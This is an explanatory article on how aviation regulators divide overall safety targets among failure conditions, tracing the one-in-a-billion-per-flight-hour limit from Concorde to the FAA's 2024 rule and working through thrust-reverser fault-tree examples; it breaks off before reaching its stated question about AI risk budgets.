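# How aviation divides an overall safety target among airspace systems and aircraft failures, and whether an AI risk budget could be divided the same way

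## Risk budgets and the arithmetic of dividing them

A risk budget is the total risk a regulator will tolerate from a stated amount of an activity, such as a year of airline flying. Apportionment means splitting that total into smaller limits for particular causes, systems or organisations. Aviation regulators have worked this way since the 1960s and have published both the limits and much of the reasoning behind them. To judge whether a regulator could divide a tolerable level of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) among developers in the same way, we first need to know what the arithmetic requires.

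The public cares about how often airliners crash overall. According to *Acceptable Level of Safety* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, regulators have to translate society's expectations into a target level of safety (TLS), the rate of fatal accidents they treat as acceptable when they design or assess an airspace or an air traffic system. But applicants seek approval for one part of aviation at a time, such as an aircraft type, a navigation system, or a change to the way controllers separate traffic. EUROCONTROL's *TLS Apportionment Method* (2003) observes that when Europe adopted a single numerical TLS for all of its air traffic management, it created the new problem of how to share that number out within and between systems. According to SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels*, one benefit of dividing the target is that a manufacturer with its own limit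 can design equipment without analysing everything around it.

The best-known numbers come from four bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts worldwide standards, and its collision target is 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour for each dimension of airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and its guidance limits each catastrophic failure condition (a state of the aircraft, caused by failures, that would kill several people) to a probability on the order of 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. That limit derives from a division of risk that the British Civil Aviation Authority worked out while certifying Concorde. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, set a maximum rate for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes.

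### Rates and exposure units

A rate is a count divided by an exposure unit, the quantity against which someone counts the risk: a flight hour, a flight, a year. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives back an expected number of accidents. Large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours worldwide in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). At a rate of 10^-7 fatal accidents per flight hour, those hours would produce

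10^-7 × 78,300,000 ≈ 7.8 expected fatal accidents.

"Expected" means the long-run average, so a year with five or eleven accidents would not be surprising. At 10^-9 per flight hour, the expected number for the same fleet is 0.078 accidents a year, or one in about thirteen years. When the expected number is this small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one accident, which is about 7.5% a year if accidents occur independently.

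Most aviation safety targets are set per flight hour, but Boeing counts accidents per departure because accidents track the number of departures more closely than the number of hours. Cruise takes up 57% of a typical 90-minute flight, but only 13% of fatal accidents happened during cruise, according to Boeing figures to 2014 reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. A long-haul airline and a short-haul airline with the same risk on every landing will therefore have very different accident rates per hour.

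Converting an accident rate per flight to a rate per flight hour requires only the average length of a flight. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft guide for navigation projects, starts from 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002. Over 207.4 million flights, that is a rate of 0.62 per million flights. The flights averaged 1.8 hours and totalled 378.5 million hours, so the rate per million flight hours is 0.34.

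An average over all flights can also hide where the risk is concentrated, so the draft gives each phase of flight its own unit: ground movements for taxiing, hours for cruise, and landings for landing. For example, pilots had electronic guidance down to the runway (a precision approach) on roughly 92% of approaches, but 17 of the 20 fatal landing accidents followed the other 8%. The risk per landing was about sixty times higher without such guidance. The drawback of using separate units is that the rates must be converted to a common unit before they can be added.

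EUROCONTROL and Boeing both count a collision between two airliners as two accidents, one for each aircraft, because both aircraft contribute to the flight hours used to calculate the accident rate. The runway collision of a DC-9 and a Boeing 727 at Detroit in December 1990 therefore appears twice in the EUROCONTROL data. Under this convention, a target expressed in fatal accidents per flight hour permits half as many collisions as it would if each collision counted once.

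### Why a fixed rate permits more accidents each year

A limit on a rate is not a limit on a number. In 2014 the jets in Boeing's count flew 56.5 million hours, so a rate of 10^-7 per flight hour allowed 5.7 fatal accidents in that year, against 7.8 in 2025. The standard had not changed, and it permitted 39% more accidents. To hold the expected number at its 2014 level, a regulator would have had to tighten the rate to 0.72 × 10^-7. (Departures grew by only 29% over the same years, so a fixed rate per departure would have loosened less. This is one more way in which the unit matters.)

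The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) made this argument when the US accident rate had been low but flat for two decades. It cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 if the global accident rate did not change, and it called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The rate fell, so crashes never became that frequent. Boeing reports that departures rose by 22% between the two most recent decades while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. The number of fatal accidents therefore roughly halved (1.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49).

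Some targets account for traffic growth. The EUROCONTROL draft started from the premise that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not rise, so it lowered every target by 5.3% a year, the highest forecast of traffic growth. After eleven years, each target would be 55% of its starting rate. Other targets include no adjustment for growth. Brooker (2004), in *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets*, complained that many targets had been devised decades earlier, ignored how much safer flying had become, and were not set for any particular year.

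### Dividing a total

The basic formula for apportionment is short:

**limit per item = total rate × share assigned to this kind of cause ÷ number of items**

Suppose a regulator will tolerate 2 × 10^-6 fatal accidents per flight hour from all causes together. It assigns a quarter of these to equipment failures and assumes that there are 50 distinct ways in which equipment could cause a fatal accident. Each of them then gets

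2 × 10^-6 × 0.25 ÷ 50 = 10^-8 per flight hour.

Of the three inputs, the total is a judgement about how much risk society will accept. The share is an empirical estimate, usually from past accidents, and it can go out of date. The number of items is a guess about designs that may not exist yet, and it is probably the easiest of the three to get wrong without noticing. If there turn out to be 80 items, every one can pass at 10^-8 and the equipment total will still reach 8 × 10^-7, which is 60% over its allowance, without the excess showing up in any single approval.

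The total also has to be larger than zero, because any share of zero is zero and no machine can meet a limit of zero. ICAO lists zero fatalities among the aspirations of its strategic plan, and the UK CAA's *Measures to achieve the Acceptable Level of Safety Performance* has no fatal accidents in commercial air transport as a primary objective. These may be the right aspirations, but apportionment can start only once an authority has stated a tolerable rate of fatal accidents.

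The arithmetic does not determine what the items should be or require that they receive equal portions. The released edition of EUROCONTROL's *TLS Apportionment Method* allows a national risk to be split by phase of flight or by function of the air traffic system, among other ways. Equal treatment is convenient but often wasteful. The EUROCONTROL draft acknowledges this problem with its own uniform 5.3% cut, noting that making precision approaches even safer may achieve less than equipping more runways for them, because the larger risk lies in the approaches without guidance.

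### Adding risks and multiplying them

Apportionment relies on addition. If each item stays within its limit, the limits sum to the total, and the regulator concludes that the whole stays within the budget. The conclusion holds under weaker conditions than people often assume. Take two hazards, one with a 10% chance of occurring in a year and the other with a 20% chance:

| How the hazards are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
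|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same year | 30% | 0% |
| They are independent | 28% | 2% |
| The rarer one occurs only in years when the other does | 20% | 10% |

The sum of the two chances is 30%, and the chance of at least one never exceeds it. In general,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and since the last term cannot be negative, the sum is always an upper bound. Any dependence between the hazards can only change the size of the overlap, which is subtracted. At the probabilities used in aviation the bound is also very tight if the hazards are independent. For 50 independent items at 10^-8 each, the sum is 5 × 10^-7 and the overlap is roughly four million times smaller. And if the question is how many occurrences to expect, as opposed to the chance of any, the sum is exact whatever the dependence.

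The bound does need a complete list of hazards. It covers only the listed hazards, each counted at its true probability, including any increase caused by the others. A hazard that nobody thought of has no assigned limit but still adds to the total risk.

Multiplication enters one level down, inside a single item. Engineers reach very small probabilities by fitting redundant parts, so that the dangerous condition arises only if all of them fail together. Say an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

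1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The correct general rule, however, is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The engineer can replace the last factor with P(B) only if A and B are independent. The right-hand column of the table shows how wrong the result can be otherwise. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives 2%, but the true chance of both hazards can be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Suppose one pump failure in a hundred comes from contaminated fluid, which disables both pumps at once. Contamination alone then disables both pumps on one flight in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100), which makes the total chance of losing both about eleven times the simple product. A third pump on the same fluid would hardly help. Three independent pumps would all fail on one flight in a billion, but contamination would still disable all three on one flight in 100,000. A single event that disables several safeguards the analysis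 treated as independent is called a common-cause failure.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) addresses this danger partly through its definition of a "single failure", which includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another. The applicant must therefore show independence before multiplying the failures' probabilities. If two pumps fail because they share bad fluid, that counts as one failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

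So a regulator can divide a budget without knowing how the hazards interact, but a manufacturer that relies on redundancy to stay within its portion needs to know this.

### Design targets, compliance thresholds and observed rates

Small rates per flight hour or per flight look alike, but people can use them for quite different purposes, and comparing them directly causes a lot of confusion.

A design target is a rate set before the system exists, which planners aim for when they decide, for example, how far apart aircraft should fly. The EUROCONTROL draft suggests reading a target level of safety (TLS) this way.

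A compliance threshold is the value against which an authority compares an applicant's calculation, which is a prediction about one design. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. The threshold is approximate, because for the rarest class of failure conditions the FAA accepts a factor of three as still "on the order of" 10^-9, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can pass. The calculation is only part of the evidence, and a passing result is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

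An observed accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of flying. The FAA distinguishes this rate from the certification numbers, which it warns "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The FAA states its goals for outcomes in different units. One goal for the period to September 2023 was to keep airline deaths below 4.9 per 100 million people on board.

Even an observed accident rate depends on the rules chosen for counting accidents. For 2025, ICAO reports four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures, among scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes above 5,700 kg. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million, and half of those accidents involved turboprops. Boeing lists three. Its list covers only jets above about 27,000 kg and omits Air India Flight 171, in which 241 people on board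 died, because the cause was still officially undetermined when the list went to press. Chance also matters with so few accidents. According to EUROCONTROL, a rate based on five accidents has a 90% confidence range from 0.4 to 2 times its value. An observed rate of half the target could therefore reflect a safer system, a narrower definition of an accident, or a lucky year.

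## How the limit of one in a billion per flight hour was derived

The 10^-9 limit comes from the apportionment formula, with a round number in each place. In an appendix to its 2024 guidance, the FAA traces the limit to the certification of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and sets out the steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the aircraft's systems, such as hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls. That gives 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour.
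3. An aircraft has no more than 100 system failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
4. Each condition receives an equal portion: 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

Vincent (2021) points out in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* that someone who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, so the starting rate is close to one accident in a lifetime spent entirely on board. The website MathPages, in *Normalized Average Probability*, restates the final limit as a one in 100 chance that a given condition causes a catastrophe during 10 million flight hours. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes in those 10 million hours is one, which is the 10^-7 rate in step 2.

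Steps 1 and 2 only describe the past. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators whose guidance closely followed the FAA's, turned them into a limit by adding the principle that systems should not cause serious accidents more often in new designs than they had in existing ones.

The accounts differ on the starting point. Vincent puts the accident rate of the 1970s at about four per million hours. Ten percent of that is 4 × 10^-7, and he says regulators chose 10^-7 because they wanted an improvement. In the FAA's account, 10^-7 only holds new aircraft to the old rate. Vincent and the FAA may have counted different kinds of accident, but regulators seem to have settled on a convenient power of ten that the data only roughly supported.

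The number 10^-7 may also be older than Concorde. According to *Aircraft system safety*, a 2006 thesis from City University in London, British companies developing automatic landing in the late 1950s asked their regulator how reliable it had to be. The regulator had years of statistics on landing accidents, which showed one accident per million hours from all causes and one per ten million from system failures. It required new systems to do better than the second figure.

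### Which authority did the work

The FAA credits the Concorde work of the 1960s to the British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which did not yet exist. According to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by the Civil Aviation Authority*, the CAA began work in April 1972 under an act of 1971 and took over the functions of the Air Registration Board, which had been responsible for the airworthiness of British aircraft since 1937.

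The Board's staff had been discussing the airworthiness of supersonic airliners since 1956. *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971), a condensed lecture on the programme, traces the Anglo-French standards for Concorde to a committee that the Board formed in 1960. The Board published those standards jointly with the French civil aviation secretariat. At the end of the process, in 1975, the CAA issued Concorde's certificate of airworthiness, according to *CAA 50 years old* (Business Travel News, 2022).

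So the Board and its French counterpart set the 10^-7 cap, and the FAA probably calls both British bodies the CAA. It is less clear who divided the cap by 100. *Aircraft system safety* dates the division to Concorde's early design stages, which would mean the Board did it. The FAA dates it to certification, which continued after the CAA took over from the Board.

Black (1968), one of the Board's officials, had described a more demanding aim in *The Airworthiness of Supersonic Aircraft*. He reported that the sponsoring governments wanted the new aircraft to be at least as safe as subsonic airliners flying at the same time. Accident rates were falling, and he expected them to be 20% to 25% lower by the early 1970s, so he concluded that the supersonic target had to be an improvement of at least 30%. The fixed baseline of 10^-6 does not account for this expected fall in accident rates.

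### Why the regulator replaced a cap on the sum

The Concorde standard originally limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions, to 10^-7 per flight hour. It gave numerical limits for less severe failures but none for an individual catastrophic condition. The FAA attributes this omission to the fail-safe principle, which rules out catastrophic single failures however improbable they are. A number for each condition might have suggested that relying on a single part was acceptable if the part was reliable enough.

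Checking the cap would have required finding every catastrophic condition on the aircraft, calculating a probability for each and adding them up, which the FAA calls "onerous and somewhat impractical". The JAA also noted that nobody can tell whether a design meets the target until engineers have analysed all of its systems together. Suppose the analyses of 99 conditions are complete and add up to 0.95 × 10^-7. The team working on the last one must then keep its probability within what remains of the cap, and a late change to the autopilot could use up that remainder.

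A fixed limit per condition removes this problem, because the landing-gear team can check whether its design passes without waiting for anyone else. But the regulator has to assume how many conditions there are, and the JAA admitted that it had assumed about 100 "arbitrarily". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took over the JAA's work on safety requirements, and its guidance, as reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), still uses that word.

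According to the FAA, the British authority assumed "no more than" 100 conditions. If that is true, limiting each one to 10^-9 guarantees a total within 10^-7. The JAA's "about 100" is an estimate, so the total could exceed 10^-7 if there are more than 100 conditions.

*Aircraft system safety* describes the step from 10^-7 to 10^-9 as a hundredfold improvement in safety. This is wrong, because the division does not change the permitted total, but the misunderstanding is probably common.

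### From British requirements to the 2024 rule

The British authority copied the Concorde provisions into its general code, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. US regulations used "extremely remote" as early as 1945, and according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it then meant what "extremely improbable" means now. In 1970 the FAA revised its rule on aircraft systems to cover multiple failures as well as single ones, and introduced probability terms without giving them numerical values.

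The FAA later provided numbers in guidance. Its *System Design Analysis* (1982) set the value for "extremely improbable" at the order of 10^-9 or less. It sorted aircraft functions into non-essential, essential and critical, and only the loss or malfunction of a critical function had to meet that value. The FAA described its numerical ranges as goals and let them overlap because probability estimates are inexact. The range for essential functions ran from 10^-5 to 10^-9, so applicants had to agree on a value with the FAA case by case.

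In 1988 the FAA replaced the three kinds of function with three classes of failure condition: minor, major and catastrophic. European regulators kept a fourth class, "hazardous", between major and catastrophic. Neither of the two FAA circulars explained where 10^-9 came from, although the second mentioned historical data on accidents and incidents. MathPages blames this lack of a rationale for years of differing interpretations among companies and regulators.

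The FAA added the hazardous class in its 2024 rule, which took effect that September. The rule requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which it defines as "not anticipated to occur" during the combined working lives of all aircraft of a given type. The 10^-9 figure appears only in the accompanying advisory circular, which does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its design meets the rule.

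### The severity ladder

The limit for catastrophic conditions is the last step on a ladder in which worse effects must be rarer. The FAA's current version has five classes:

| Class | Effect of the failure condition | How often it may occur | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | 10^-3 |
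| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote: not expected on each aircraft, but possibly several times across a number of them | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to do its job reliably, or a small number of other people are seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote: possibly a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 10^-9 |

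An analysis of an aircraft electrical system in *Aircraft system safety* applies these graded limits. Losing one of the power channels (a "bus") has a limit of 10^-3 and a calculated probability of 2.75 × 10^-4. Losing two particular channels has a limit of 10^-5, and losing two of the units that control and display the electrical system has a limit of 10^-7. Losing all four direct-current channels, including batteries, has a limit of 10^-9 and a calculated probability of 5.34 × 10^-11, almost twenty times lower than the limit.

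After the first numerical limit, each limit is a hundred times stricter than the one before. The derivation above explains only the bottom row. For the other rows, the regulators' general principle is that less severe conditions may be more frequent, which does not require a factor of 100. The FAA's guidance also sets no cap on the combined probability of hazardous conditions, and a single one may be as probable as all the catastrophic conditions together were supposed to be.

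With steps this large, the boundaries between classes matter a great deal. While the FAA was preparing the 2024 rule, Canada's regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA refused because this would have departed from its past decisions and the European definitions. The FAA had also noted that a "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class meant one, but it dropped the note after manufacturers objected. Applicants have drawn the line between hazardous and catastrophic differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people on board and fleet size, and the FAA will continue to accept that. Two conditions with the same expected deaths can therefore have limits that differ by a factor of 100.

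### Changing the assumptions

Since the derivation has only three inputs, it is easy to see how much each of them matters.

| Inputs | Resulting limit per condition |
|---|---|
| Original: 10^-6 accidents per hour, 10% share, 100 conditions | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| 300 conditions | 3.3 × 10^-10 |
| 20% share | 2.0 × 10^-9 |
| Baseline of 0.34 × 10^-6 (large Western-built jets, 1990–2002) | 3.4 × 10^-10 |
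| Baseline of 0.038 × 10^-6 (Boeing's three fatal accidents in 2025) | 3.8 × 10^-11 |
| 300 conditions, 20% share and the 1990–2002 baseline | 2.3 × 10^-10 |

The comparison is rough because the newer baselines count fatal accidents while the original counted "severe" ones, and because a rate based on a single year is unreliable. Still, most of the plausible changes make the limit stricter.

The FAA's objectives for catastrophic conditions apply to each condition separately and do not limit how many there may be. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions and the limit for each stays at 10^-9 per flight hour, the permitted total is 3 × 10^-7. If every condition is at 3 × 10^-9, which the FAA can still accept, systems alone could cause 9 × 10^-7 accidents per hour, nearly the entire rate from all causes that the derivation started from.

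The count of catastrophic conditions also depends on how finely an analyst divides the failures. Vincent observes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, and gives as examples an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays when the pilots cannot see outside. But many combinations of failures in different systems can lead to a loss of control. An analyst who lists loss of control as ten conditions instead of one gives it ten allowances of 10^-9. A limit per condition therefore works as a budget only if people agree on what counts as one condition.

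The limit is based on the share of past accidents caused by aircraft systems, so doubling that share doubles the limit. This seems backwards, because a kind of cause that has produced more accidents is allowed to produce more in future. The share can also rise without any change in the systems themselves. If better training halved all the other accidents, the systems' share would rise from 10% to about 18%. Applying the new share to the old total of 10^-6 would then loosen the limit because pilots had improved.

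The largest gap comes from the baseline, because flying has become much safer since it was set. At 10^-7 per hour, system failures alone could have caused 7.8 accidents to large jets in 2025, more than twice the three fatal accidents that Boeing counted from all causes. A regulator who repeated the derivation today, on the principle that new aircraft should be no worse than existing ones, would arrive at a limit well below 10^-9.

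### A fleet of a thousand aircraft

The definition of "extremely improbable" refers to the life of a fleet, so the natural test of 10^-9 is to multiply it by one. Take a successful type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years:

1,000 × 3,000 × 25 = 75 million flight hours.

A single catastrophic condition at its limit would be expected to occur 75,000,000 × 10^-9 = 0.075 times in the life of the fleet. The chance that it ever happens is about 7%, so it is reasonable not to expect it. But if the type has a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is 7.5, and the chance that none occurs in the fleet's life is about one in 1,800.

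Both results are consistent with the rule because the definition applies to each condition separately. Each of the hundred conditions can be "not anticipated to occur" even though the fleet as a whole is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe.

As fleets grow, a condition can also meet the numerical limit but fail the written definition. In a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, one condition at 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.75 times, with a better than even chance of occurring at least once. On any ordinary reading, that would fail the definition.

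The FAA says its original, broader objective for the term was that the condition should not occur on any airliner to which the standard applies. Because the FAA approves one type at a time, in practice it considers only whether the condition would occur during the life of that type. The world's large jets fly slightly more hours in one year than this example fleet flies in 25 years. If all of them were subject to the same condition at the maximum allowed rate, it would occur about twice in 25 years at the 2025 level of flying.

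### What the FAA says the numbers mean

The FAA's values are for evaluating hazards that are "statistically controllable", meaning roughly those for which engineers can estimate failure rates. The FAA warns against treating the values as accident-rate goals, and it does not regard 7.5 crashes per fleet as acceptable. Its main aim when it introduced the values in 1982 was to prevent the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

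The 2024 rule exempts some mechanical dangers from the numerical scheme and covers them with other requirements: engine parts that burst through their casing, debris from propellers and certain jammed flight controls. It also exempts emergency exits and lighting. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment.

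The FAA keeps the Concorde values because, it says, the safety that manufacturers achieve in service with fail-safe design and a combination of numerical and qualitative guidance "continues to be acceptable". The accident record supports this. If airliners had a hundred failure conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, systems alone would cause more fatal accidents than now occur from all causes. Evidently most aircraft have fewer such conditions, or have conditions with probabilities well below the limit, like the electrical failure at 5.34 × 10^-11.

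This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it says little about 10^-9 in particular. Manufacturers also had to rule out catastrophic single failures, and inspectors used their judgement throughout. Perhaps a limit of 10^-8 with the same engineering discipline would have produced a similar record. (Whether anyone can confirm a probability of 10^-9 in the first place is a separate problem.)

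According to *Aircraft system safety*, Concorde's reliability group at the British Aircraft Corporation, one of the aircraft's two manufacturers, warned against becoming "probability happy". The group had at first concentrated on failure probabilities almost to the exclusion of engineering judgement. The danger was that adjusting numbers to reach a target would hide more basic questions about how the systems performed and interacted.

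### Air taxis and calls to revisit the assumptions

Regulators have since extended the limit to aircraft very different from Concorde. In 2021 Vincent reported that EASA planned to apply 10^-9 per flight hour to catastrophic failures of air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The limit covers air taxis in the "Category Enhanced" group, which will carry passengers over congested areas. Minor failures of these aircraft may occur at up to 10^-3 per hour, as on airliners.

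None of the three inputs was available for air taxis. They had no accident record to provide a baseline or a share for systems, and the assumption of 100 conditions was about large aircraft. EASA was asking them to meet the airliner standard, not deriving a new one. That policy is defensible when passengers are unlikely to accept a lower standard. The number of crashes would depend on how many air taxis fly. Suppose 10,000 of them each flew 2,000 hours a year. One condition at its limit would cause a crash every 50 years on average, and a hundred would cause two crashes a year, mostly over cities.

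Vincent also argues that regulators should revisit the assumptions behind safety assessments after an aircraft enters service. He found no systematic process for doing this throughout a type's life, although investigators may reopen an assessment after an accident. Modern aircraft can transmit large amounts of operating data at low cost, and he wants manufacturers to use it to keep their assessments up to date. The FAA's 1979 certification data sheet for Concorde is a modest precedent. It required operators to re-evaluate reliability whenever they modified certain systems, but not routinely.

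His proposal concerns the assumptions made for each aircraft, such as how often a part fails, which are the easiest to test because parts fail often enough to count. Operating data could also show what share of accidents and near-accidents now begin with a system failure, which would replace the 10% estimate. To check the figure of 100, regulators would have to collect the lists of catastrophic conditions that manufacturers already prepare for certification, agree on how to count them, and add up the calculated probabilities for whole aircraft. The Concorde authorities, working without modern computers, found that sum too laborious.

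## How a manufacturer shows that a design stays within its limit

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure condition is rare enough. Engineers work down from the whole aircraft to its parts, setting a requirement for each. They then work back up from the parts they have chosen to check that the total is acceptable. The FAA draws this process as a V, with the preliminary design on the left and the final design on the right.

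The example in this section is a thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it deploys in flight, the pilots may lose control, as happened in the 1991 crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. The design below is simplified and invented, as are its numbers.

### Identifying the failure condition

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, and work out what would happen if each function failed or operated at the wrong time. For example, an aircraft needs more runway if a thrust reverser fails to deploy after landing, and could be destroyed if one deploys in flight. Engineers can do this before they know which valves or computers will perform each function. The FAA wants the assessment early in a project because the severity of a failure condition determines its limit, and the limit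 affects the design.

Engineers also have to consider failures in combination, because several that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. Engineers who analyze one system at a time may miss this.

For thrust reversers, the FAA lets manufacturers either show that the aircraft can fly on and land safely after any in-flight reversal, or assume that it cannot and meet the requirements for a catastrophic condition. Boeing combined the two for the MD-11. It showed that pilots could keep control at some speeds and altitudes, and depended on the reverser's reliability at the others. The example below assumes that an in-flight reversal is catastrophic.

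### Allotting the limit to components

Next, the engineers draw a fault tree, with the failure condition at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. They add probabilities where any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply them where several independent failures must occur together.

The example aircraft has two engines with one reverser each. Deployment of either reverser would be catastrophic, so the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour has to cover both, and each engine is allotted half of it, 5 × 10^-10.

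Each thrust reverser has two protections against deploying in flight. A valve keeps hydraulic pressure away from it until landing, and a mechanical lock holds it shut. The reverser deploys in flight only if the valve opens by mistake and the lock has failed. If the valve opens while the lock is working, the crew gets a warning and mechanics repair the valve before the next flight. But if the lock breaks while the valve is closed, the failure is latent, meaning that it stays hidden until mechanics next check the lock or the valve also fails.

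The engineers might allow the valve 10^-5 failures per hour and require that the lock's average chance of being broken be no more than 5 × 10^-5:

10^-5 × 5 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour.

Other splits would give the same total. For example, the lock could be ten times as likely to be broken if the valve were ten times as reliable. The FAA's circular lets the manufacturer choose how to split the total.

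### Checking from the parts upward

Once real parts exist, engineers list the ways each can fail and trace the effects upward, which the industry calls a failure modes and effects analysis. They then replace the allotted failure rates in the fault tree with those of the real parts. If the valve turns out to fail at 2 × 10^-5 per hour, the total for the aircraft doubles to 2 × 10^-9, which the FAA could still accept as "on the order of" 10^-9. The engineers could also bring the total back down by having mechanics check the lock twice as often.

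The result depends on the quality of the inputs. The FAA wants failure rates for mature parts, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in, and prefers rates from actual service. It acknowledges that the data are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, so manufacturers should estimate cautiously.

Some inputs to a safety analysis are far less certain than the failure rate of a valve. The FAA's list of accepted values gives the probability that a flight will need a stall warning as both 10^-2 per flight, from "in-service observation", and 4 × 10^-6, from a Dutch study. The engineer's choice between these values could change the result of an analysis by a factor of 2,500.

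Engineers can also overlook a failure mode, since they usually list only the dominant ones. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. A complete list is impractical for modern microcircuits, so engineers analyse the circuit's functions instead. They can compensate for the lost detail by assuming that every failure leads to the condition they are worried about.

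### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the condition: take away any one of them and the condition does not occur. The reverser example has two:

- valve 1 and lock 1
- valve 2 and lock 2

If valve 1 and lock 2 fail, each engine still has one working safeguard, so these two failures do not form a cut set. The failures of valve 1, lock 1 and lock 2 would together cause a deployment, but this set is not minimal because the deployment would happen even if lock 2 worked.

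An engineer can reduce a large fault tree to a list of cut sets, then multiply the probabilities within each set and add the results. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of the condition, even if the same part appears in several sets. The list also shows how many failures it would take to cause a catastrophe, which the total probability does not.

### Average probability per flight hour

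To compare the condition with its limit, engineers calculate an average probability per flight hour in four steps:

1. Determine the length and phases of an average flight.
2. Calculate the probability of the condition on a given flight, including the chance that a hidden failure was already present at the start.
3. Average that probability over all the flights in a maintenance cycle, or in the life of the aircraft.
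4. Divide by the length of the average flight.

Suppose that the average flight lasts two hours, the valve fails 10^-5 times per hour, the lock fails 10^-6 times per hour, and mechanics check the lock every 100 hours, or 50 flights. The chance that the valve opens by mistake is 2 × 10^-5 on every flight. The chance that the lock is broken grows with each flight since the last check, from 2 × 10^-6 by the end of the first to 10^-4 by the end of the fiftieth. Its average is 5.1 × 10^-5. Multiplying gives

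2 × 10^-5 × 5.1 × 10^-5 ≈ 1.0 × 10^-9 per flight,

and dividing by two hours gives 5.1 × 10^-10 per flight hour. With two engines, the aircraft as a whole comes to about 1.0 × 10^-9, so it just meets the limit.

The interval between checks has a large effect:

| Mechanics check the locks | Probability of a deployment, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Before every flight | 4 × 10^-11 |
| Every 100 hours | 1 × 10^-9 |
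| Every 1,000 hours | 1 × 10^-8 |

The parts are the same in all three rows, but the last result is 250 times the first. The claim that the aircraft is safe enough therefore depends on mechanics whose work may come decades after certification. The FAA's 2024 rule requires manufacturers to identify the checks the analysis relies on and list them among the limits that operators must observe. To show why maintenance matters, the FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after part of the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch wore out from lack of lubrication.

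The FAA wants manufacturers to install monitors that reveal a hidden failure when it happens, rather than rely on checks to find it. If monitors are impractical, it prefers automatic tests or checks by the pilots to maintenance at long intervals.

### How an average can hide a dangerous flight

With checks every 100 hours, the example meets the limit on average. But on a flight where one lock has already broken, only the valve prevents a deployment, and the probability of one is 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the limit. The average is still acceptable because a given lock is broken on only about one flight in 20,000.

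People have long debated whether this should worry a regulator. The expected number of accidents depends only on the average, so a regulator who cares about that number alone has no reason to object. Some argue, however, that no aircraft should fly for long in a state where one more failure would be catastrophic. In US working groups, specialists on different aircraft systems agreed that hidden failures needed to be controlled but proposed inconsistent criteria. In 2006 the FAA asked another group to reconcile the criteria, and that group reported in 2010. European regulators adopted its approach in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024.

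The 2024 rule keeps the average and adds limits for catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA requires the manufacturer to show three things:

- Further protection, such as a second lock, is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe is on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less. This is the limit on residual risk.
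- The probability that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000. This is the limit on latency. If several hidden failures could each combine with the same second failure, their probabilities must be added together.

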